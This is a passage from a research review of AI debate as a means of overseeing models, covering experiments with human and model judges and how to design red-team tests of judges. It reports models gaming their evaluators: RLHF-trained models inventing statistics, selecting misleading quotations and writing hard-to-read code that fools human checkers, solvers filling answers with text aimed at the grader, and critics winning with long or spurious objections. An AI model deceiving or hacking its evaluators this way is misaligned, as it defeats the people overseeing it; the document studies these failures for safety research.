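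However, these trends come from language models acting as judges. Human judges saw only one level of optimisation, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 candidates for each argument and one was selected for its persuasiveness. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, against 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. Nobody measured whether they did better with these debaters than they would have done with weaker ones. The judges were also unusually good, because Khan and colleagues trained 30 recruits and kept the 21 whose verdicts agreed best with the others' and whose explanations were best.

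Other conditions favoured the honest side. The models had been trained with rewards for honesty, and Khan and colleagues note that it is unclear how debate would fare with models that set out to deceive. They also expect debate to fail here without the quotation tool, because a dishonest debater could invent a rival version of the story and the judge could not tell. They read the debates that people had judged wrongly and found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the honest side, usually a poor choice of quotations. Choosing the best of 16 drafts is a weak search compared with training, and the errors it produced are a poor guide to those that training would produce.

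A later experiment took the search further, using only model judges. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, began with 35 written debating strategies in seven styles, such as rational argument, appeals to authority and deception. In each of 20 generations the strategies competed, the weaker half of each style dropped out, and a model wrote variations on the survivors. As in the earlier study, strategies that won more often also led judges to more correct answers. But in the run the paper describes in detail, rational strategies led the ratings for most of the search and deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. This is one run with a small model and may mean little, but it is a reason not to assume that the link between persuasion and truth would survive a much longer search.

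### Training on approval without an opponent

Developers usually train language models on people's opinions through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect ratings, fit a *reward model* that predicts them, and train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. This resembles debate training without an opponent. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained this way becomes more accurate or only appears to.

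Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer QuALITY questions about stories and defend its answers, and another to write short programs. They did not tell either model to mislead. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on arguments about such stories and the other on the general preferences of users of a public chatbot site. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot had shown that people check code with a few simple tests.

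Then 45 people judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which is too long to read in that time. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Their pay depended on getting the verdict right.

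| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward from verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward from general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

*Human judgements before and after training, from Wen and colleagues. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both times.*

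The models' answers were hardly more correct than before training. On the story questions, in the first row of the table, the evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The programming evaluators put in slightly more effort after the models were trained, spending slightly longer on each program and writing slightly more tests.

The trained models learned to get past the checks that people make. On story questions, they invented statistics, chose quotations that suited the wrong answer, and argued consistently for one answer, whereas the original model sometimes switched answers partway through. Their programs had fewer helper functions and more nested loops, which made them harder to read, so evaluators relied on running tests. Incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original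 model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator recognized only the original model's program as incorrect.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a commentary on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the training. The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the questions had no determinable answer. The reward model never saw the stories, so the model being trained could learn only to sound right. In their reruns, it gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. For the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

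They then repaired one of the three settings, the story questions with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the sign of cheating, a rising reward with falling accuracy, disappeared. It also disappeared when they changed the model and the prompts but kept the stories cut short, though the model then learned little. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task.

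The original team replied that truncation is common in practice and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, since real evaluators often lack time to check a long source. The critics' case is convincing for ordinary RLHF, and the table probably exaggerates how much a well-run training process would mislead people. Even so, people who looked at real outputs with the relevant passage in front of them accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. As a test of human judges, the study shows that a small model trained on feedback from a judge that cannot check anything can learn to fool people, and that these people's own checks did not make up for that judge's limits.

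### An opponent and something to check

Optimisation helped in Khan and colleagues' study and hurt in Wen and colleagues'. Wen's models had no opponent, which explains much of the difference, as the consultants in Khan's experiment show. But the studies also differ in what the judge could check. Khan's judges had verified quotations, whereas the reward models used to train Wen's models had nothing to compare an argument with. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the story, training made the model more accurate even without an opponent.

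In the OpenAI debates, the honest debater was skilled, knew the right answer and could respond to every argument, but still lost to obfuscated arguments. No single quotation can settle a physics problem that takes 30 steps to explain. So far, having a debater argue each side has helped in short debates about facts that a line of text can establish, and has failed in debates where the truth depends on a long chain of reasoning. Liu and colleagues' debates fall between the two, since the evidence was in the story but the rebuttals could not respond to the tricks.

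None of these projects trained two debaters to compete for human judges' approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a debater instructed to lie and fabricate until the judge picks the wrong winner, but that judge is a language model.

In the theorems, a person answers a small leaf question at the end of the debate. This should be more like checking a quotation than assessing a physics argument, which counts in favour of the optimistic evidence. But the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out ended in claims where the judge had to tell 96% from nearly 100%, and none of the three later studies tested people on distinctions that fine.

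## How to design a red-team test of human judges

Wen and colleagues came closest to the kind of test that a debate theorem needs, but their attacker had no opponent, they measured only one amount of training, and their evaluators judged whole answers. A test for debate has to address all three limitations, and the design decisions this requires depend on one another.

### Stating the claim

A test can refute only a claim that someone has stated precisely. Take the earlier example of a literature review that needs 1,000 judgements about flaws in studies and tolerates 5% of them being wrong. The claim about its judges might be:

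> Biology graduates who read a study's methods section and one paragraph from each debater will be wrong on fewer than 5% of the review's questions, whatever the dishonest debater writes, as long as an equally able honest debater replies.

The judges have to answer leaf questions from this review, not judge whole debates or answer items from a general question bank. If the protocol takes the majority of 21 answers, the test has to check whether the majority is right, so each data point requires 21 verdicts. If the protocol uses the judges' stated confidence, their pay has to reward honest probabilities. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged their programming evaluators from answering "50%", and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

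### Finding questions with known answers

To count errors, the researcher has to know the right answers, and the judges must not be able to look them up. In a comment on *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify an error rate when many of the questions that matter have no source of correct answers. A test can only use questions that have such a source, and each way of finding such questions makes the test somewhat less realistic.

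| Source of questions | Advantage | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| A text that only the debaters can read | The answers are certain and cheap to obtain | The judge lacks a fact, not the expertise to understand it, and a quotation can settle the matter |
| Programs with a full set of tests | A computer checks the answers | Covers only work that a computer can check |
| Specialist knowledge | The judge really does know less than the debaters | Experts have to check the answers, and some judges may already know them |
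| Real work with planted flaws | Resembles the work that debate would supervise | Planted flaws may differ from those that a trained system produces |

Carro and colleagues took the specialist route but acknowledge that domain experts did not verify their statements. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, UK AISI accepts hiding information from judges as a stand-in for limited expertise, but also asks for a set of debate questions on which a dishonest system could win with an obfuscated argument. These questions would be useful for testing whole debates.

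Judges may also know more than the researcher assumes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and concluded that the methods had probably worked partly because the evaluators knew things the models didn't. This advantage shrinks as models improve. A separate group should therefore answer the questions without debaters. Online participants may also paste a question into a chatbot, and then the test measures the chatbot. Supervised sessions prevent this but cost more.

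The share of false claims matters too. UK AISI points out that human auditors who see almost nothing but acceptable work may struggle to stay attentive. Judges who know that half the claims are false will be more suspicious than judges who rarely see a false claim. A test with 10% false claims is closer to real supervision, but it needs five times as many verdicts as a test with 50% to collect the same number of verdicts on false claims.

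### Giving the honest side a fair chance

Supporters of debate claim only that lies lose against good opposition, so the test needs an honest opponent who replies. Two copies of the same model are the simplest way to match the debaters' general ability, but the researcher still has to check that the honest copy is useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested this with model judges on code and logic problems. Debate beat consultancy only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarising them. To check for these conditions with human judges, a researcher can have the honest debater answer the questions alone and record how often judges open the source after reading a reply.

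The honest debater can stay fixed while the attacker improves, or both can improve. *Can we trust the judge?*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a proposal by Buhl and colleagues to train one debater adversarially while the other stays fixed. This puts the most pressure on the judge, but the attacker may learn to exploit its opponent's habits, and the test would count that as judge error. Training both debaters on the same number of verdicts is closer to debate training. If the budget allows only one version, training both is a better fit for a claim about equally able debaters.

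### Setting the attacker's budget

An attacker's budget can be computing time, drafts per question, hours of human work or verdicts from judges. The researcher should vary one and hold the others fixed. Verdicts are usually the best one to vary because debate training also learns from verdicts, and because people's time is expensive. The attacker can get extra feedback from a model that imitates the judges. The model that Wen and colleagues used for programming correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as the human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

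The plan should state exactly what feedback the attacker receives, which could be only the verdict or also the judge's reasons, confidence and earlier answers. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, distinguish adversaries that respond to a person's past choices from those that fix their moves in advance. The attacker should receive at least as much feedback as a debater would get in training.

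The attacker should try to make judges accept false claims and reject true ones. The lying debater in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* has to do both, defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. A test that covers only the defence of false claims will miss judges who can be persuaded to reject true ones.

Researchers can write the attacks by hand, but if none of them work, the researchers may just have run out of ideas. For the related problem of testing safeguards against sabotage, UK AISI suggests training the attacker with reinforcement learning, partly because current tests rely heavily on the researchers' skill.

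### Separate people for developing and confirming attacks

An attacker who tries many methods will find some that look strong by luck, so the test needs two groups of judges. The *development group* supplies the verdicts that guide the search, and the *confirmation group* judges questions after the attack is final. The two groups should have no people or questions in common.

Dezfouli and colleagues tested an adversary in a game where a player chooses repeatedly between two squares and sometimes receives a reward. The adversary decides when each square will give a reward, and it tries to steer the player towards a target square. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it cannot simply assign more to the target. The researchers fitted a model to existing data from 484 people, trained the adversary against that model, and then tested it on 157 new people. The model chose the target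 square 76.4% of the time and the new people chose it 70% of the time, compared with 50% for players with no preference. The drop could come from differences between the two groups of people, as the researchers suggest, or from differences between the model and people. Testing only on the model would have overestimated the adversary's effect on the new group.

Economists call the general problem the *winner's curse*. In MIT's *How to avoid a "winner's curse" for social programs*, the economist Isaiah Andrews explains that a programme picked for its good trial result tends to disappoint when tried again. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) gives confidence intervals that allow for the selection. Retesting on new people is simpler and also shows whether the attack works on new questions.

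### Plotting error against budget

The main result is a curve showing how the confirmation group's error rate changes with the attacker's budget. The curve starts at a budget of zero, where the dishonest debater lies as well as it can without feedback. Nonzero budgets should grow by a constant factor, such as three, because the attacker usually learns less from later verdicts than from early ones. Comparing the curve with the error rate of the group that saw no debaters shows whether the debate helped at all.

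Researchers should count false acceptances and false rejections separately. *Can we trust the judge?* recommends signal detection theory, a method from psychology that measures people's ability to distinguish two things separately from their tendency to say yes. An attack that makes judges suspicious of everything might lead them to accept 1% of false claims instead of 4%, but reject 20% of true ones instead of 4%. A researcher who counted only false acceptances would conclude that the attack had made the judges better.

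The researcher should also plot the honest side's win rate in complete debates at each budget. This rate can fall faster than leaf accuracy once debaters steer towards questions the judges tend to get wrong.

### Fixing the rules in advance

Before the confirmation group starts, the team should write down what counts as failure, when the search stops and which participants to exclude. Otherwise it can keep searching until it finds an attack, or stop early to get a reassuring result. If the team retests five harmless attacks, each with an independent 5% chance of looking harmful, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%.

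Liu and colleagues publicly registered their plan before the study and listed their departures from it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) locked the specification of each stage with a hash before that stage began. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters a single character, so it can show later that nobody edited the plan.

Decisions about which participants to exclude need particular care. Liu and colleagues dropped 31 of 400 participants for reading implausibly fast or failing a check on the story. Those exclusions make sense in a study of how rhetoric works, but if the judges in a real debate system sometimes skim, a red-team test should count their errors. The simplest solution is to report the error rate with and without the excluded participants.

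### A worked example

A team wants to test the claim about biology graduates. It collects 300 questions from the review, and specialists with access to each study's raw data settle the answers. Two copies of the same model debate each question. The attacker tries several methods of writing the dishonest paragraph, each on 50 development verdicts, and keeps the one that causes the most errors. A budget of 100 verdicts lets it try two methods, 300 lets it try six, and 1,000 lets it try twenty.

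At each budget, 300 new judges face the winning method, and each answers one of the 300 questions. Another 300 judges see a dishonest debater that has had no feedback, and a further 300 see no debaters. In total, the test needs 1,000 development verdicts and 1,500 confirmation verdicts, which would cost $3,750 at five minutes each and the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid. Biology graduates would probably cost more.

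With 300 verdicts, the team can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% if the judges make 8 errors or fewer, and above 5% if they make 22 or more. Any number in between is inconclusive. The team decides in advance that only the results at the largest budget will settle the claim and that the other groups will be used to draw the curve. If the true error rate under attack is 2%, the judges will pass, with 8 errors or fewer, about 85% of the time. If it is 3%, they will pass less than half the time, and the team would need about 630 verdicts to raise that to 80%. Carro and colleagues calculated that 200 participants would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect when comparing groups, but the sample size for a test against a limit has to be based on that limit.

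These figures assume that every verdict comes from a different person. If 30 people answer ten questions each and each person's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the 300 verdicts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones.

Now suppose that all twenty methods have a true error rate of 4%, so the claim is true of them. Each method should cause about 2 errors in 50 verdicts, but the best of the twenty will cause 4.9 on average, an apparent error rate of 9.8%. A team that reported the development result would wrongly reject the claim. Retesting removes this bias, because 300 new judges will make about 12 errors whichever method won. Collecting more development data reduces it, as *Overcoming the winner's curse* shows for product experiments. With 200 verdicts per method instead of 50, the apparent error rate of the best method falls to 6.8%.

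Retesting the chosen method does not show whether another method was stronger. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the error in estimating the chosen option's value from the loss caused by not choosing the best one. If one of the twenty methods fools judges 10% of the time and the others 4%, a test with 50 verdicts per method will identify the strongest only about half the time. For a worst-case claim, missing the strongest method matters more than the estimation error because it makes the judges look safer than they are. The team can reduce this risk by collecting another 100 development verdicts on each of the five best-performing methods before choosing one.

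The table gives three invented outcomes.

| Verdicts available to the attacker | Flat | Rising | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debaters | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 300 | 1 | 5 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 8 | 26 |

*Errors among 300 confirmation verdicts.*

The flat curve supports the claim against this attacker. At the largest budget, the error rate is below about 2.1% with 95% confidence, and extra feedback did not help the attacker.

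The rising curve also passes the rule, since 8 errors are few enough. But the error rate has climbed from 0.3% to 2.7%, and if the budget made no difference, a trend this steep would appear only about 1% of the time. If the curve continued at the same rate, it would cross 5% at around 25,000 verdicts, though this is a very rough guess because the counts are so small. The team can say that the judges withstood a search of 1,000 verdicts, but it has no reason to expect they would withstand a much larger one.

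The 26 errors in the saturating curve are too many for the claim to hold. The error rate has levelled off at about 9% and is below 12% with 95% confidence, so a review that tolerated 15% wrong judgements would withstand this attacker. Either the judges have a limited set of weaknesses that this kind of attack can reach, or the attacker has run out of new attacks.

A plateau can also be temporary, particularly when the budget is the number of attempts at each question. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why average success over many problems can improve much more slowly with extra attempts than success on any single problem. Suppose each attempt fools the judge 10% of the time on half the questions and 0.1% of the time on the other half. The attacker will have succeeded on 52% of the questions after 50 attempts, only 55% after 100, and over 99% after 5,000.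 Looking at each question separately would show whether the judge is safe on the remaining questions or the attacker just needs more attempts.

### A found attack and an unfound one

A single confirmed attack that reliably pushes the error rate above 5% refutes the claim, however the attacker found it, because the claim covered anything the dishonest debater might write. The team can then change the instructions, the protocol or the judges, but this produces a new claim, which needs a new search and new people.

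In the flat case, a failed search supports only the conclusion that attackers built from this model, with up to 1,000 verdicts of feedback and an equally able opponent, made these judges err on less than about 2.1% of the review's questions. A better attacker might cause many more errors. UK AISI also warns that a system may carry out some attacks so rarely that a limited test would probably miss them.

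A failed search is more reassuring if the attacker was likely to find any weakness that existed. The team can estimate that likelihood by planting weaknesses. For example, it could leave the explanation of crossover trials out of the instructions for one group of judges, without telling the attacker, and see whether the attacker learns to exploit the gap. Dezfouli and colleagues ran a similar check when they first tested their adversary on an artificial learner whose algorithm they knew.

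Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the judges have a serious weakness. If the attacker finds eight of ten planted weaknesses but no serious natural one, that estimate should fall to about 17%. If it finds two of the ten and no serious natural one, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. Both figures assume natural weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones, which is probably too generous, because the team can only plant weaknesses it has thought of.

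### Other ways the test can mislead

Participants from online platforms may not resemble the judges in the claim. Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. If such participants fail, that does not refute a claim about trained specialists, and their success may not carry over either, since a person doing one paid task may be more alert than an employee on the five-hundredth question of the week. When the intended judges are too expensive for the whole experiment, the team can develop attacks on cheaper participants and use specialists only to confirm the results. This approach may miss attacks that work only on specialists, such as those that exploit a shared assumption in their field.

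Leaving out the honest debater usually makes judges look worse, because nobody exposes the lie. A failure in that setting therefore does not refute a claim about debate. If the honest debater is more able than the attacker, judges may pass a test they would fail if the debaters were evenly matched.

If a team tests the wrong unit, the result is hard to interpret whether the attack succeeds or fails. For example, the team might test whole debates instead of leaf questions, or a single argument when the claim covers a whole review. An argument that fools everyone about one study shows that the judges have a weakness, but it doesn't invalidate a review that tolerates 50 wrong judgements. The team has to show that the attacker can produce misleading arguments for more than 5% of the studies.

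## Language models as stand-in judges

The attacker in the worked example learned from 1,000 human verdicts, which would cost about $1,500. Debate training needs far more verdicts, and waiting for people to supply them would slow every step. Researchers who want to study how a full training run affects a judge therefore use a second language model as the judge.

Model judges are cheap enough that Carro and colleagues could collect more than 75,000 decisions from them, compared with 507 from people. A researcher can also *freeze* a model judge, leaving its weights unchanged throughout, so that any drift in its verdicts must come from what the debaters have learned. And researchers can train debaters to fool a model judge as thoroughly as they like without deceiving any people. The evidence is mixed on what such experiments reveal about human judges.

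### Experiments from 2024

Many of the studies with human judges hid a story from the judge, so a debater could help just by quoting it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. On these tasks the judge saw the whole problem but was a weaker model than the debaters and less able to solve it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal summarise the result as a smaller advantage for debate over consultancy than in the hidden-story studies. Debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone.

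Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained the debaters as well, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). A small open model argued against copies of itself about stories the judge could not read, and half the time it had to defend the wrong answer. After training, it won 82.5% of its debates against the version it had started from. Its judge, a model about as capable as GPT-4, also became more accurate. The stronger debaters used more evidence from the story, but Arnesen and colleagues saw no sign yet that explicit refutation affected the judge's decisions.

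They had trained their judge to be well calibrated because, as Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge in Khan and colleagues' earlier study of persuasive debaters believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. More persuasive consultants were almost certain to reduce that judge's accuracy, so part of the contrast between debate and consultancy in that study came from the particular judge. With the calibrated judge, debate was still the only protocol in which stronger debaters significantly improved accuracy.

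### A full training run against a frozen judge

The most thorough experiment so far is in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human ratings in RLHF with a model's. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in American mathematics competitions. The judge was a smaller frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

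In the version without debate, the model writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and writes a short argument against it before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, the critic's reward is the remaining share, and one set of weights is trained for both roles. A third version rewards the solver for matching the answer key, which gives a rough estimate of how much the model could learn from a judge that was always right. The other two versions use the key only for measurement.

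The main measure of the judge is the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, a number that is 1 when the verdicts match the truth exactly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. Let TP and FN be the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and let TN and FP be the numbers of wrong solutions that it rejects and accepts. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

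An invented example shows why plain accuracy would be a poor measure. In it, 75 of 100 solutions are right. At first the judge accepts 70 of the right solutions and 10 of the wrong ones, so its accuracy is 85% and its coefficient is 0.58. After the solver learns to get almost any solution accepted, the judge accepts 74 of the right solutions and 23 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls only to 76%, but its coefficient falls to 0.17.

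Without a critic, the judge's coefficient fell steadily during training, and the solver's reward kept rising while its true accuracy fell. With a critic, the coefficient held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The two-point difference rests on three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several solutions to one problem as independent. They attach more weight to what happened after the peak. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when performance peaks, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful than one that reaches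 it and then declines.

Without a critic, the solver used authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts rather than becoming subtly misleading. By 30% of the way through training, about nine in ten of its solutions contained text that was unrelated to the mathematics and could only influence the grading. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, these habits mostly did not develop, although the solver still took shortcuts.

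Tricks of this kind transfer easily to new questions. When the team cut the training set to a fifth, the model trained on the answer key did much worse on unseen problems than on its training problems. The gap was smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. The team's explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. In terms of the earlier calculations, a debater that has found such a weakness does not need to search again for each question.

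### When the critic does the hacking

The critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic's attacks grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer texts. Kenton and colleagues solved this with a penalty for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the rules restrain them. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

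Some critics were prompted to confirm correct solutions and put the truth before winning, while others were prompted to make the strongest case against the solution. Both groups ended up behaving identically, rarely conceding and often quibbling over the wording of the problem, because they were rewarded for rejections regardless of the prompt.

A second test used the answer key as the critic's training signal. The critic learned to judge whether a solution was right reasonably well, but improved slowly when it had to persuade the frozen judge of the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge was too noisy to learn from or too hard to persuade. The 2018 hope is that honest debaters will make the truth convincing, but here a model that could recognise the truth had trouble getting a weak judge to accept it.

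In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the judge got worse because the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies partly to the problems. Wells's solver had almost mastered them before training began, so the researchers had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

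A judge can get worse and still train a better solver of mathematics problems. Suppose that harsh critics have made the judge accept only 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but it still accepts them at three times the rate of wrong ones, so training keeps pushing the solver towards right answers. A debate theorem, however, requires the judge's errors on the questions that debaters raise to stay below a fixed limit, and a rise in the trained system's accuracy is not evidence that they do.

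An extra round of argument, in which the solver answers the critic, can make up for a weak judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The judge was then easily swayed, and critics won largely by bluffing. With the extra round, the judge did better, and the solver became nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra round made no difference with the normal judge.

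### Cheaper substitutes for training

Training runs are expensive and hard to analyze afterwards. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) describes a substitute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the resulting debates. The researchers could then use the scores to calculate what would happen if either side picked its best argument out of *n*, without generating more arguments. For each question, writing the arguments cost about $500, and having the weaker model judge the roughly 50,000 debates cost about $3. Human judges would cost $75,000 at $1.50 per verdict, the price in the worked example.

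On programming problems without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge liked best made the answers less accurate. Adding a critic made this loss of accuracy smaller. Letting the critic also pick its best argument made no measurable difference, though the main experiments covered only 28 questions and could have missed a small effect. Selection within one question cannot find a trick that works on every question, and Kenton and colleagues saw such a trick after training. A protocol that fails this low-compute selection test is probably not worth training on, but one that passes may still fail in training.

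Elasky and colleagues used no optimisation. They paired a stronger model with a weaker judge in five combinations and had the judge mark the stronger model's solutions to coding and logic problems. In three combinations, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy, on a scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers, by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many right answers as under consultancy. In the other two combinations, debate made no difference, and the judge checked solutions far less often once a critic had spoken. Five combinations are too few to separate these conditions from general ability, as they acknowledge.

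The judges' difficulties are clearer when the questions are beyond them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested weak model judges on expert-level science and general knowledge. The judges were 49.2% accurate with standard debate and 62.1% accurate with a protocol in which the two advisers could change their minds and had to identify the exact point in dispute. However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow their instructions, and say both methods are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest adviser. A worst-case claim is about dishonest advisers, so the 13-point gain has little bearing on it.

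These studies disagree about whether rebuttals help. Elasky and colleagues found that they made no difference. Arcadia Alignment found that they helped on programming problems and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, and Kenton and colleagues found that they helped only a weakened judge. If results vary this much across model judges and tasks, a result from a single model judge is weak evidence of what people will do.

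### Do the findings carry over to people?

A model judge could predict people's behaviour in two ways. It could show which protocol works better, or it could show which arguments mislead.

A protocol's effect on model judges doesn't always match its effect on people. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate helped the human judges but mostly did not help weaker models that judged the same kind of debates. A team that had tested debate only on those models might have dropped it. The opposite mistake is equally possible, since a protocol can work with model judges because they attend to details that people would skip.

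On arguments, the detective debates of Liu and colleagues are encouraging, because manipulations that passed a screening by six models also shifted people. Their paper omits the comparison of human and model judges that they had registered, but they published every model verdict. A count of those verdicts shows that the models chose the manipulated side 75% of the time, 25 points above an even split. The shift among people was 8.6 points, about a third as large. Some of that gap is an artefact, because the same verdicts decided which debates stayed in the study, and selecting debates that moved the models overstates how easily models are moved.

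The six models also differed in how often the manipulations changed their verdicts. GPT-5.4 switched sides from its verdict on the unaltered debate in 23 of the 64 manipulated debates, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 4. A researcher who had used only Gemini might have concluded that the tricks hardly work. Rahman and colleagues similarly found that speaking order affected GPT-4o more than it affected a small Qwen model. The people in Liu's study were much more accurate when the side accusing the culprit went first.

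A model can share people's general biases without making the same mistakes. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) describes model-simulated jurors that reproduce several findings from legal psychology, such as early impressions that are hard to shift. For red-teaming, what matters is whether the same arguments work on both people and the model. Suppose people and a model each err on 5% of questions, and their errors are unrelated. If an attacker collects 100 questions that the model gets wrong, people will get about 5 of them wrong, the same as in a random sample, so searching against the model hasn't helped the attacker against people. A transfer test therefore has to check whether people fall for arguments screened against the model more often than for unscreened ones.

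Vision researchers have faced this problem for longer. Small changes to a picture can be chosen to make a neural network misclassify it. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that such changes also influence people's classifications, but far less than the machines'. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement between people and networks on adversarial images was weak and varied greatly between participants and pictures. It fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for details such as which answers participants could choose from. Apparent transfer in debates could likewise come from something other than a shared weakness. For example, people and models may both prefer a manipulated argument because it is clearer or better informed than the one it replaced.

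If an argument found by searching against a model also misleads new human judges, it counts fully against a claim about people. A search against a model that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a failed search against people, because people may have weaknesses that the model lacks. A tired person, for instance, may skip a check that a model performs every time. Conversely, a model may accept text that no attentive person would take for mathematics. Searching against several dissimilar models can expose more weaknesses, but nobody knows how much of human error this covers.

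### Practising on a model of people

A stand-in can also be a model built for one task, rather than a general-purpose language model. Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversary against a small neural network that models people's choices in one specific game, because people respond too slowly to supply the many examples that training needs. The adversary still uses the network when it faces real people. The network then takes in each person's actual choices instead of making its own, and its internal state indicates what that person is likely to do next.

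In the two-square game, about three-quarters of the adversary's effect on its practice target carried over to new people (20 of 26.4 percentage points). This share is much higher than in the detective debates, although the figures are not strictly comparable. The method also steered people in two other tasks, one about holding back a response and one about sharing money.

Transfer was better here because the practice target had learned from people playing the same game. But choosing between two squares is much simpler than judging an argument. Dezfouli and colleagues also note that the adversary creates situations that were rare in the recorded data, so the method works only if the model's predictions still roughly hold there. That condition would be harder to meet in a debate. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 follow-up, found that adversaries like these distort only some aspects of behaviour.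 In the two-square game, the only significant changes were in how the model responded when a choice brought no reward. A practice target can therefore predict people well on average and still be a poor guide if it is wrong about the one response that the adversary uses.

For debate, the equivalent would be a model fitted to human judges' verdicts on the same kind of leaf question. The attacker would practise on this model, and new human judges would then evaluate the attacker's arguments. Since the attacker will move towards arguments unlike those the model was trained on, the researchers would have to collect human verdicts on the new arguments and refit the model, probably several times. This costs more than using an off-the-shelf judge but much less than using people for every verdict.

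### When the model is the real judge

In some systems, a model is the actual judge rather than a stand-in for a human. A developer might train the debaters against a model fitted to human verdicts, like the reward model in RLHF. Kenton and colleagues describe using a trusted model of the previous generation to judge the next one, and suggest that advanced AI may actually be developed this way. In both cases a model judges the debaters, so they will learn to exploit that model's weaknesses.

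When a language model judges debates in training, an attack on that model tests the judge directly, because researchers can run it on the same weights and instructions that training will use. Whether the attack would also fool a person matters less. Text that any human reader would dismiss still exposes a serious weakness if it reliably makes the model favor the debater who uses it.

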